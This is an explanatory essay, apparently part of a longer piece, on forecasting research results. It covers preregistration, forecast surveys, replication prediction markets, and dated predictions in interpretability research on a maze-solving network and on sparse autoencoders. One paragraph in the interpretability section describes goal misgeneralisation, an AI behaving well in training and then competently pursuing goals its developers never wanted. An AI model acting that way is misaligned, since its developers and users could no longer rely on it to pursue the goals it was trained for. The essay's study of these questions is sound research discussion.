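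A smaller comparison in sport science deals with one of these problems by matching papers on journal and year. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, compared ten Registered Reports with 59 ordinary articles:

| Hypotheses counted | Registered Reports | Ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|
| First in each paper | 70% | 86% |
| All | 54% | 79% |

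The difference for first hypotheses could easily be due to chance (p = 0.095). The difference for all hypotheses is statistically significant, but 41 hypotheses from ten papers are weaker evidence than 41 from separate papers, because hypotheses in the same paper tend to succeed or fail together. In both kinds of paper, the first hypothesis was supported more often than the rest, so Scheel's figures may be higher than they would be if every hypothesis were counted.

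Ordinary preregistration has a less impressive record. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded Registered Reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same years. They found neither a lower rate of positive results nor smaller effects in the preregistered studies, but their estimate is imprecise enough to allow a moderate difference in either direction. The preregistered studies also had larger samples, averaging about 960 participants compared with 537, according to the team's later summary, *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could hide a drop in false positives.

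The contrast with Registered Reports still makes sense, because a journal that has accepted a paper in advance will publish it even if its predictions fail, and a registry can't make a journal do that. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a scoping review, found only limited evidence on how Registered Reports affect psychology. The studies in these comparisons were not randomly assigned to a format.

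### When papers depart from their plans

A registered plan can prevent flexible analysis only if researchers follow it or admit that they didn't. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. Of the studies that could be assessed, 52% left out a registered hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% reversed or otherwise changed the direction of a prediction. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked methodological details and that researchers frequently departed from their plans without saying so.

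The pattern is similar in EEG research, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp and offers many ways to process the signal. In *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues looked for registered studies and the papers that came from them. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, they found 385 registered studies, 92 of which had led to published papers. Only 15 of those papers fully matched their plans, and on average the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered.

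These figures don't show that most of the researchers were p-hacking. Peter Clayson, who led the EEG study, thinks that busy researchers don't bother to report small changes they expect to be harmless. He adds that nobody really knows how much effect many of these changes have on the results. When a paper leaves them out, readers can't tell whether they were harmless or produced the finding.

Simmons and colleagues want at least some reviewers to check a paper's sample size, conditions, measures, exclusions and main analysis against its preregistered plan. When a paper departs from its plan, reviewers can also ask to see the original analysis. Clayson's team also departed from the plan it had registered for its own study, but its paper lists the changes.

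## Surveys and markets that forecast research results

A registered plan records what a team intends to test, but usually not what other people in the field expect the test to show. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, proposed that social scientists collect forecasts of a study's result before anyone knows it. Readers can later compare the result with the forecasts.

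The three economists also set up a website for this, the Social Science Prediction Platform. Researchers post surveys that take 5 to 15 minutes, and forecasters, who may be academics, policymakers or members of the public, predict the results. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of "Obviousness" with Prediction Platforms* explains that researchers can look at the forecasts while designing a study or wait until they have their own results. In a talk, *Forecasting Research Results*, Vivalt said the site keeps a time-stamped record of when researchers look because some need the forecasts early to improve their design, while others should wait until the end to show that they didn't adjust their analysis to produce a surprise. Vivalt also worried that without a shared site, hundreds of researchers would send requests to the same few experts.

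The site has collected 76,313 predictions on 150 studies. According to its newsletters, the *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors whose Registered Reports it has accepted to post them there before they have outcome data.

### Answering "we knew that already"

Arthur Schlesinger could dismiss the research on soldiers as obvious because nobody had recorded what people expected it to find. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, a set of slides on how researchers use forecasts, describe a study that had such a record. Its authors gave "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and counted how many came back. They varied the amount of money inside, and economists forecast the return rates:

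| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast | Wallets returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

People returned fuller wallets more often, but the economists had expected the amount of money to make almost no difference, and their forecast for empty wallets was 30 percentage points too high. A reader who learned only the result could easily find it obvious, since keeping $94 feels more like stealing than keeping an empty wallet does.

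A critic could still reply that the researchers asked the wrong people, or that he would have forecast the result correctly himself. An inaccurate average forecast shows that the result wasn't common knowledge among the people asked, but it can't refute him, because some forecasters may have been right.

### When finding nothing is informative

Journals are often reluctant to publish a null result, in which a study finds no clear effect, but forecasts can show that such a result is informative. Suppose a trial finds that a training course raises employment by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 5. The trial seems to have found nothing when compared with zero, the usual benchmark. But if the average forecast was 8 points, the trial has ruled out the effect that forecasters expected. It can do this only because its estimate is precise. An interval from −9 to 11 would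 include both zero and 8, so the trial would teach us little.

In a reply to a blog post about the 2019 proposal, Marc Winokur described his team's randomised trial of a child welfare programme. Before the trial, some stakeholders expected the programme to make children less safe. The trial found no difference in safety, and Winokur thought people accepted the research more readily because the team had asked about expectations first.

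Evans and colleagues suggest testing results against the average forecast instead of zero. When they did this for published studies, more results differed significantly from the forecast than from zero. Part of the reason may be that forecasters usually expect effects that are too large. If they tend to expect twice the true effect, we should read their forecast of 8 points as 4, which is within the trial's interval of −3 to 5. A paper that reports a surprise should make clear whether it used the original forecast, which records what people believed, or the corrected one, which better estimates what they should have believed given their record.

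A researcher could also abuse these comparisons by recruiting forecasters who are likely to be wrong, so that her result looks surprising. Evans and colleagues list such strategic incentives among their caveats, and add that there is little evidence on the effects of collecting forecasts. In particular, the case for forecasts as a remedy for publication bias rests mostly on the argument that editors should find a well-documented surprise interesting.

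### What 53,298 forecasts showed

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger.

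These findings are compatible. Suppose three programmes raise school attendance by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and forecasters expect 4, 5 and 6. They ranked the programmes perfectly, but every forecast is 3 points too high. Someone who predicted no effect each time would be off by only 2 points on average. Halving the forecasts gives 2, 2.5 and 3, which are off by half a point on average. In a thread about the paper, Vivalt recommends shrinking forecast effects by about half.

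The correction matters when researchers decide how many people to recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a simple two-group experiment needs about 390 people per group. If the true effect is half as large, it needs about 1,570. A team that trusted an uncorrected forecast would probably miss a real effect.

Academics were somewhat more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in a study's field didn't help. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had found much the same in an experiment where online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under different incentives. They asked 208 academic experts to predict the effects of 15 treatments. Experts with more citations, a higher rank or a background in the relevant field were no more accurate. Averaging helped far more, as the mean forecast was more accurate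 than 96% of the individual ones. If this holds generally, it weakens the objection that researchers asked the wrong specialists. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as the tendency to expect large effects.

People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt traces this to differences between people. Suppose Ines misses by ten points when she rates her confidence at 8 out of 10, and by nine points when she rates it at 9. Tom misses by five points when he rates his at 3, and by four when he rates it at 4. Each of them does slightly better when more confident, but across all four forecasts, higher confidence goes with larger errors. The data showed this pattern, with a weak positive link between confidence and accuracy within each person. Anyone combining forecasts should therefore give more weight to people with a good record than to people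 who sound sure.

Some forecasters did consistently well across studies. Members of a paid panel were more accurate than other users, but people who had made many forecasts were not. In 2025, DellaVigna and Vivalt also invited forecasts of their own study's results before publishing it.

The design of a survey can also affect the answers. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (2020), DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt randomly varied how they asked for forecasts of three Registered Reports. Most of the changes made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range. Some of the apparent optimism on the platform may therefore come from the sliders.

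Forecasts can also help researchers choose what to test. The 2019 proposal gives the example of a team with a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force but only enough participants to test three. The team could drop the ideas that good forecasters expect to fail, or test those whose results seem hardest to predict. Evans and colleagues collected 104 papers with forecasts, covering more than 3,000 outcomes, and checked how often forecasters correctly picked the better of two policies. Some ways of combining the forecasts beat random guessing, but a method meant to replace some experiments needs to do better than that.

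### How a prediction market works

Surveys usually count everyone's answer equally. In a prediction market, people choose how much to bet, so someone who thinks the current forecast is badly wrong can move it further by betting more.

Suppose Tom's research group opens a market on whether his next model will score above 65%. A contract pays 1 unit if it does and nothing if it doesn't. In a small group, someone who wants to buy may find nobody willing to sell, so the group uses an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. Science markets generally use a formula by the economist Robin Hanson, the logarithmic market scoring rule:

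price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

Here s is the number of contracts the program has sold, minus those it has bought back, and b controls how slowly the price moves. With b = 100, trading could go like this:

1. The market opens with s = 0, so the price is 0.50, or a forecast of 50%.
2. Ines thinks the chance is 70%. She buys contracts until the price reaches 0.70, which takes 100 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 85 contracts. The price rises as she buys, and she pays about 51 units in total.
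3. If the model scores above 65%, her contracts pay 85 units and she earns a net 34. If it doesn't, she loses the 51.
4. Tom thinks the chance is 55%, so he bets against the result until the price falls to 0.55. He loses about 24 units if the model scores above 65% and gains about 41 if it doesn't.
5. Nobody else trades, so the market's forecast is 55%.

In general, a trader who raises the price from p to q gains b × ln(q/p) if the result occurs and loses b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. Each amount is b times the difference between the logarithmic scores of the new and old prices. Traders therefore profit by improving on the previous forecast, and they expect to earn most by moving the price to the probability they believe. If Ines thought the chance was only 60%, she would expect to gain 2 units by stopping at 0.60, but to lose 0.2 overall by continuing to 0.70.

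The program can lose money, and the organisers cover the loss. If the price starts at 50%, they can lose up to b × ln 2, or 69 units in this case. A higher b makes it more expensive for one person to move the price, but also increases the organisers' maximum loss. The price is only roughly a probability, since traders may run out of money or stop trading early because they dislike risk.

### From Hanson's proposal to replication markets

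In his 1990s paper *Could gambling save science?*, Hanson suggested betting on scientific questions. According to *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, he hoped that markets would help scientists reach agreement faster and counteract popular but inaccurate beliefs. Funders could use the markets to encourage research on a question without picking a research group.

A bet on a theory is hard to settle. In *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, which tested such markets in the laboratory, Almenberg and colleagues point out that scientists rarely settle a hypothesis with a single event and usually come to agree on it gradually. An experiment is easier to bet on because traders can agree beforehand how to judge its outcome.

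Replications suit markets particularly well because each repeats a published experiment by a documented method, and traders usually bet on whether the effect will again be statistically significant in the same direction. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the first large test of these markets for their 2015 paper, alongside a project that repeated studies from three psychology journals. They opened 44 markets in two batches, in 2012 and 2014, and gave each trader $100 to bet with.

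Three similar projects followed, and Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the results. In every project, the traders had first answered a survey about the same studies. The table counts a forecast as right if it was at least 50% and the study replicated, or below 50% and it didn't. The last column shows how often someone would have been right by always guessing the more common outcome:

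| Replication project | Studies | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 37.5% | 70% | 58% | 62.5% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Studies in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

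Like the 30% in Brier's rain example, the baseline in the last column comes from the results themselves, which is slightly unfair to the forecasters. Still, the markets in the psychology project got 28 of 40 studies right, while betting on failure every time would have got 25. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021) notes that this difference isn't statistically significant and that the second batch of markets did much worse than the first. The pooled evidence is stronger, since prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, which would be extremely unlikely if traders knew nothing.

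Traders were too optimistic here as well. The average price implied that 63% of the studies would replicate, so a low price was more informative than a high one. Of the 31 studies that traders expected to fail, 28 did, but only 47 of the 72 that they expected to succeed did. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) argues that reliable predictions of success would be more useful, because they would show which findings are safe to rely on without a new study. Some of the traders' apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments, though, because the two earliest replication projects were too small to detect every real effect reliably.

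A simple rule based on the original p-value was right as often as the markets. Studies with an original p-value of 0.005 or below replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest, so predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73% of the time. The markets' probabilities were more informative than this yes/no rule, with a correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.46. But p-values are available without running a market, and traders could see the original papers, so some of the information in the markets' probabilities probably came from those papers.

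*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* compared prediction market prices before and after trading. The organisers set each opening price from the original study's p-value. The opening prices correctly predicted the outcomes of 76% of the replications, and the final prices 69%. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that trading improved the forecasts.

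### Three thousand papers and 37 answers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the largest programme so far, SCORE, to find faster ways of judging whether published findings are credible. SCORE involved 865 researchers and claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication teams repeated studies from 164 papers, and 49% of the papers replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 individual claims, or 55%, replicated.

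Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers. Replication Markets used surveys and markets, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues compare both teams' forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. Both teams had a 0.76 chance of giving a higher forecast to a study that replicated than to one that failed, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

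The Center for Open Science reports higher success rates, 76% and 78%, but these are for the best-performing version of each method. Picking the best of several versions after seeing the results usually overstates how well that version would do next time. With only 37 replications, even the 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. SCORE therefore supports the earlier finding that researchers can forecast replications moderately well, but it doesn't show whether trading or discussion works better.

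### Markets on new experiments

Most scientists want to forecast new experiments, which have no original result to study. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes…*, tried forecasting such experiments in another DARPA programme. They used 22 hypotheses about what makes groups innovate, all of which another team would test in a multiplayer online game called Boomtown.

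Traders bet on whether the data would support each hypothesis, meaning the result would be at least ten times as likely under that hypothesis as under a specified alternative. They bet on the size of each effect in separate markets and also answered a survey on both questions. Neither the markets nor the survey predicted the results well.

The sample was small, with 39 traders rather than the planned 50. If new experiments were as predictable as replications, a study with 22 hypotheses would have had an 83% chance of finding at least suggestive evidence that the markets worked. Not finding it is some evidence, though not conclusive, that these experiments were harder to predict than replications. All the hypotheses also came from one game, so a single wrong assumption about how people would play it could have made many forecasts wrong.

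People can sometimes forecast the results of new experiments. The average forecast on the Social Science Prediction Platform was informative, and Viganola and colleagues mention an earlier project in which survey forecasts of new studies had a correlation of 0.71 with the effects. Forecasters may find it easier to tell a strong treatment from a weak one across unrelated studies than to rank 22 hypotheses about the same game. There is still much less evidence on markets for new experiments than on markets for replications.

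### Choosing between a market and a survey

AI researchers have tried a survey about emergent misalignment (harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task a model was trained on) and a market on the researcher Stephen Casper's list of interpretability predictions. The replication projects provide the best comparison of surveys and markets, because the same people answered the surveys and traded in the markets.

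Across the 103 studies, the markets' lead of 73% to 66% could easily be due to chance. Gordon and colleagues did find a significant difference in the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which was 0.384 for markets and 0.423 for surveys. But forecasters can shrink this gap on average by exaggerating their confidence, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages. When Gordon and colleagues rounded each survey answer to yes or no and used the share of yeses as the forecast, the surveys' gap fell to 0.39, almost the same as the markets'.

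Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found the same pattern. Both methods were right about 18 of the 28 studies. The markets had smaller absolute errors, but Brier scores did not clearly differ (0.22 for the markets and 0.24 for the surveys). Market prices correlated more strongly with the outcomes than survey forecasts did (0.43 compared with 0.26). Overall, the evidence suggests that markets have a small advantage at most. The comparison may overstate how accurate surveys are on their own, because people who knew they would soon bet on the same questions might have answered more carefully. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest testing this by randomising the order of the survey and the market.

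Markets cost more than surveys. For the Boomtown experiment, Viganola and colleagues gave 39 traders $50 each, or $1,950 in total. For the survey, they picked two winners at random and paid each up to $100, depending on the accuracy of their forecasts. Standing survey panels also cost money. The Social Science Prediction Platform offers panel members $400 a year and a $300 bonus for high accuracy, according to a post that DellaVigna (2025) shared, and the Sloan Foundation (2025) granted $500,000 to extend the platform. Researchers can also ask language models for forecasts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) considers these forecasts useful for policy and research.

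When a market has few traders, one person can have a lot of influence on its prices. In the Boomtown markets, b was 50 and a contract paid 100 points, so moving a price from 50% to 70% cost about 2,550 points. Each trader had 10,000 points for the 22 yes/no questions, enough to move three of the prices that far alone. Other traders can profit by correcting a bad price, but only if they notice it. Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, admits in *Aschwanden's teaser subtitle* that its prices were noisy. In an earlier market, one trader made much of his money with a program that reversed half of any wild trade by a new account.

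More trading doesn't always make a market more accurate. The pooled replication markets averaged 76 trades per study, and about 90% of the improvement in accuracy came within the first 69. Almost two-thirds of the improvement came in the first hour, but it took just under a week to reach 90%. Towards the end, prices fluctuated without becoming consistently more accurate. A research group could probably close its market after a week without losing much accuracy.

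**Leaked results.** Suppose one of 50 forecasters has secretly seen the result, and the others give it an average probability of 60%. If she answers 100% in a survey, the average rises to 60.8%. In a market with b = 100, she could risk 369 units to push the price from 60% to 99% and make a profit of 50. The market's forecast would be very accurate but useless as a record of what people had expected. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked everyone who signed up whether they had inside information and excluded one member of the replication team. Excluding insiders would be harder for a research group, since the people best placed to forecast a training run may already have looked at its early results.

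Forecasters have less reason to work hard on a question that will probably never be resolved. According to *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), another team would randomly choose about 200 claims to test. There were about 3,000 papers to forecast, so each had roughly a 1 in 15 chance of counting. One participant skimmed 2,578 papers at about two and a half minutes each and still finished first in six of the ten market rounds (*What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It*). Surveys have the same problem. DellaVigna and Vivalt, for example, had no results for 34 of their 100 projects. But a survey answer, unlike a trade, doesn't tie up money while the forecaster waits.

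Organisers can use forecasts to choose which studies to replicate. Center for Open Science's *Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments* describes a project in which 162 social scientists traded on whether experiments from the journal *PNAS* would replicate. The organisers then replicated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random, so every study had some chance of being replicated. Of the 12 highest-priced studies, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 lowest. That comparison leaves out most of the studies in the middle, where forecasting is hardest. The organisers had also run a survey, and its results had a correlation of 0.90 with the market prices, according to *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. Using the survey instead would probably have selected many of the same studies.

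## Predictions in interpretability research

Unlike people who bet on replications, interpretability researchers often start without a specific number to predict, because they want to describe what happens inside a neural network and can't be sure what kind of description will fit. Even so, Alex Turner asked readers in 2023 to predict his own team's results, and in 2024 Stephen Casper publicly predicted what another group's next paper would contain.

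### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

Turner's team studied a network that other researchers had trained to move a virtual mouse through mazes. The mouse started in the bottom-left corner, and the network earned a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and the mouse learned to reach it reliably. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetched it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they worry that an AI system could behave well throughout training and then competently pursue something its developers never wanted.

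The network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers in 15 layers and receives an image of the whole maze at every step. Turner had a stake in the results because he favours shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several goals, each of which gets stronger in situations like those where pursuing it earned rewards.

Each member of the team recorded predictions during the project. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), which Turner posted as TurnTrout after the first phase of experiments, lists questions about the results. Turner invited readers to answer them before they saw the results, which he promised to share whether or not they were impressive. Otherwise readers could have guessed that the experiments had worked, since researchers rarely write up experiments that fail. He also promised to post the team's answers in a retrospective.

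The team already had results when it posted the questions, so readers could guess some of them from the wording. One question was whether the network stores some influences on the mouse's choices in an obviously readable form. The example given was a positive number that marks where the mouse is trying to go and can be changed to redirect it, which is very close to what the team had found.

### What five readers expected

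Five readers answered most of the questions with probabilities:

| Claim | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team can't easily edit the network to send the mouse to a range of chosen places in at least 75% of mazes | 75% | 7% | 15% | 20% | no answer |
| It can, by changing at most 0.01% of the activations | 15% | 35% | 10% | 40% | 1% |
| The network stores some influences on the mouse's choices in an obviously readable form | 65% | 99% or 15% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
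| The network has a single goal that it plans towards | no number | 0.5% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| It has several goals that depend on the situation | no number | no number | 60% | 20% | 15% |
| It has something weirder | no number | 99% | 30% | 70% | 5% |

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Reader A had talked to the team about its results and tried to answer as if that hadn't happened, though Fischhoff's students found it hard to set aside what they knew. The conversation doesn't seem to have influenced A's answers much, since A was the most doubtful of the five readers about editing.

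### One activation out of 32,768

The team published *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* on 11 March 2023. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16 numbers. Each grid works roughly like a blurry map of the maze. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. Ten other channels also tracked the cheese's position.

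Turner then set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value at a different spot on the map. The mouse often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese. Turner had changed one activation out of 32,768, or about 0.003%, which is within the strictest limit in his question.

The edit less clearly meets the rest of the question. The team reported that it worked reliably when the target was in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere, and the mouse was hard to steer at all in one of the three randomly generated mazes they displayed. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later measured the effect more carefully in a paper with the same title as the post, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, and concluded that changing one activation "can only partially retarget the policy". For every square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities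 that the mouse would make each correct move along the shortest path from the start. On 13-by-13 mazes this averaged 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the eleven channels.

Those figures are probabilities for each correct move, not success rates for reaching the target. A mouse that makes each correct move with probability 0.647 has only a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a mistake, although it might still arrive after a detour. The paper also found that steering got harder the farther the target was from the path between the start and the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team hadn't found.

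None of this gives the share of mazes in which the mouse can be sent to "a range of" destinations, so two colleagues with the question and the full results could reasonably disagree about whether reader A or reader B was right. If a handful of targets in the upper right is enough, B was right, and the result carries 0.1 bits of surprise for B and 2 bits for A. If the mouse has to reach most squares in most mazes, A was probably right, and the result carries 0.4 bits for A and 3.8 bits for B.

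Another reader ignored the template and wrote a better question. This reader was 75% sure that the team would not find a way to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes by editing less than 10% of the activations. An edit would count if the mouse reached the target corner at least a third of the time, within the number of steps it usually needs to reach cheese in the top right. The team's results somewhat support this prediction, but the team didn't report that measurement, which anyone with the network could still make.

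Turner had a hunch that moving the positive numbers would move the mouse, but "in a fit of passion" he tried it before writing anything down, so he has no prediction of his own to compare with the result.

### Readable, but as what?

The claim about readable storage came true because the result met the example it gave. The team changed a positive activation, and the mouse changed course. Readers D and E did best, each giving the claim a 90% chance. B gave 99% if the question included the network's detection of the cheese and 15% if it meant something close to the final decision.

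The same ambiguity came up after the results. A commenter asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode the network's estimate of the cheese's location. Someone replied that changing this estimate counts as redirecting the agent's pursuit of cheese. B had already noticed that the question allowed both readings, and was the only one of the five to give each a separate probability.

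The team also checked whether the eleven channels carry anything besides the cheese's location. If they don't, replacing their activations with those from a different maze with cheese in the same place shouldn't affect the mouse's behavior. Across 200 mazes, this swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork 11% of the time, compared with 40% for a swap from a maze with cheese somewhere else. This suggests that the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, but also carry some other information.

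Which reader did best on the question about goals depends on whose conclusion we accept. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the situation, which favours reader C and counts heavily against E. But the team included the main proponent of a theory that predicts this result. B could point out that the team had also written that the agent's goals were richer than "get the cheese" plus "go to the top right", and that in some mazes the mouse goes to neither. Another question asked whether the team "will conclude" that the network combines a cheese-seeking part with a corner-seeking part. B refused to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want". The complaint was fair, because readers had to forecast the researchers' opinion as well as the network's behaviour.

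Turner had also asked whether the team could make the mouse get the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often while reducing its trips to the corner by no more than a quarter. The evidence on this is only partial. The team recorded the activations with and without cheese in a maze, took the difference, and subtracted this "cheese vector" as the mouse moved around. The mouse then ignored the cheese most of the time, so the answer for 50% is probably yes. However, the team mainly reported the probability of a first step towards the cheese at the fork, rather than how often the mouse reached it, so the answers for 90% and 99% are still unknown.

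### Which mazes make the mouse turn

The predictions about maze layout are easier to check. Most mazes have a fork where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. Reader D estimated the probability that each of several distances affects the choice there, with the other distances held fixed. Mini and colleagues ran the mouse through 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a fork and had cheese outside the training area. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the probability of an outcome. They also looked at 13 networks, including the main one, that were trained with cheese in areas of different sizes.

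| The mouse is more likely to take the cheese when this distance is shorter | D's credence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | 90% | Supported, in all 13 networks |
| Cheese to corner, in steps | 92% | Unclear |
| Fork to cheese, in steps | 73% | Supported, in all 13 networks |
| Fork to cheese, in a straight line | 70% | Weakly supported, in 9 of 13 networks |
| Fork to corner, in a straight line | 35% | Not supported |

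The second row is unclear because the different measures of distance between cheese and corner are strongly correlated. On its own, the number of steps has the effect D expected. The effect reverses when the regression also includes the other distances, but the direction of any single factor's effect is unreliable when the factors are this similar.

In the last row, D did better than the team, because D's credence of 35% was a mild doubt in the right direction. Turner and his colleagues had expected the mouse to seek cheese more when the fork was near the corner, because such mazes look more like the ones it trained on. Their March analysis of four factors found the opposite, and they said they were confused. In the later analysis, the distance between the fork and the corner on its own predicted the mouse's choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese", and the team dropped it.

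Of the three distances, the straight-line distance from fork to cheese best separates Turner's shard theory from the rival view that the agent simply wants its reward soon. Such an agent should care how many steps away the cheese is, but not how close it is in a straight line. Turner suspected that straight-line distance would matter anyway, and testing this was the one behavioural experiment he proposed before the project began. The effect did appear, but with the weakest support of the three. A regression using all three distances was right about 82.4% of mazes, and leaving this one out lowered that only to 81.7%, while always guessing "cheese" gets 71.4%. Of the 13 networks, three showed no effect and one showed the reverse.

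### The retrospective

In the March post, the team again said that it would publish a review of its predictions, but the review doesn't seem to have appeared. In the October paper, the team mentions that some results matched its expectations and others surprised it, but it doesn't review the recorded predictions. Readers know from the March post that the team had predicted the straight-line effect and got the sign of another effect wrong, but they can't see how confident anyone was or what else the team predicted.

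Turner kept the other promise, to share the results, and he deserves credit for reporting the effect that baffled him. But nobody enforces an informal preregistration. A journal editor who held the original list would at least have asked him to go back over the old answers, which is dull work compared with the next experiment.

One reader of the questions asked whether the team had also written down what it expected both if a given assumption held and if that assumption failed, as Ines did in her log entry. The public template had no space for these predictions.

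Turner published three of his own credences about whether adding and subtracting vectors would work beyond mazes. Early in the project he gave 60% to the claim that the method could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023, after some other vectors failed on the maze network, and raised it to 65% on 9 March. In May 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because the company had amplified one internal feature. A comment under the March post then claimed credit for the early prediction, calling it "extremely prescient" and describing it as 60% credence that the technique would be a big deal for language models.

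The written claim was narrower than that, because the post added that whether the method would work well, deeply or reliably was "another question entirely". A 60% credence in something that comes true also deserves little credit, since the outcome carries 0.74 bits of surprise, compared with 1 bit for someone who said 50%. The prediction would be impressive if there were a record of other researchers saying 10%, but nobody seems to have collected one. Still, most people who say they foresaw a technique have no dated probability on record.

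### Sparse autoencoders

Channel 55 is unusually easy to interpret. A single activation in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for combinations of activations that have a clear meaning. Anthropic found its Golden Gate Bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list.

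It works in three steps:

1. The language model reads a token, which is a word or part of one, and the researchers record its activations x at one layer.
2. The autoencoder converts x into a strength for each feature, f₁ to fₙ, where n can be in the millions.
3. It adds up the features, each multiplied by its strength, to get an approximate copy x̂ of the original activations.

In training, the autoencoder adjusts its numbers to make this quantity small:

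‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises using features at all, so most strengths end up at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the large model that Anthropic studied in 2024, about 300 features were active on an average token, according to *Reading*, a blogger's notes on the paper. Researchers can collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. To test the guess, they turn the feature up or down and watch what the model does.

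Experiments may not give a clear answer. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze work, studied an agent with several kinds of target. The agent's channels didn't specialise as the cheese channels had, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers learned the same mixed encoding.

### Ten predictions about one paper

Casper had long argued that interpretability researchers show off attractive examples and neglect to test whether their tools beat simpler ones. On 5 May 2024 he posted ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, which came out later that month. The page for a betting market, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, preserves his wording. In short, he predicted that the paper would include:

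| | Prediction | Credence | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People looking at what activates a feature, to see whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Turning hand-picked features up or down to see what changes | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
| 5 | Evidence that a model loses unforeseen abilities when it runs through the autoencoder | 20% | No |
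| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data covered | 25% | No |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault that the training data did not cover | 5% | No |
| 8 | Detecting unusual inputs because the autoencoder copies them badly | 15% | No |
| 9 | Training the model to resist disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| 10 | Making arbitrary edits that nobody had hand-picked | 5% | No |

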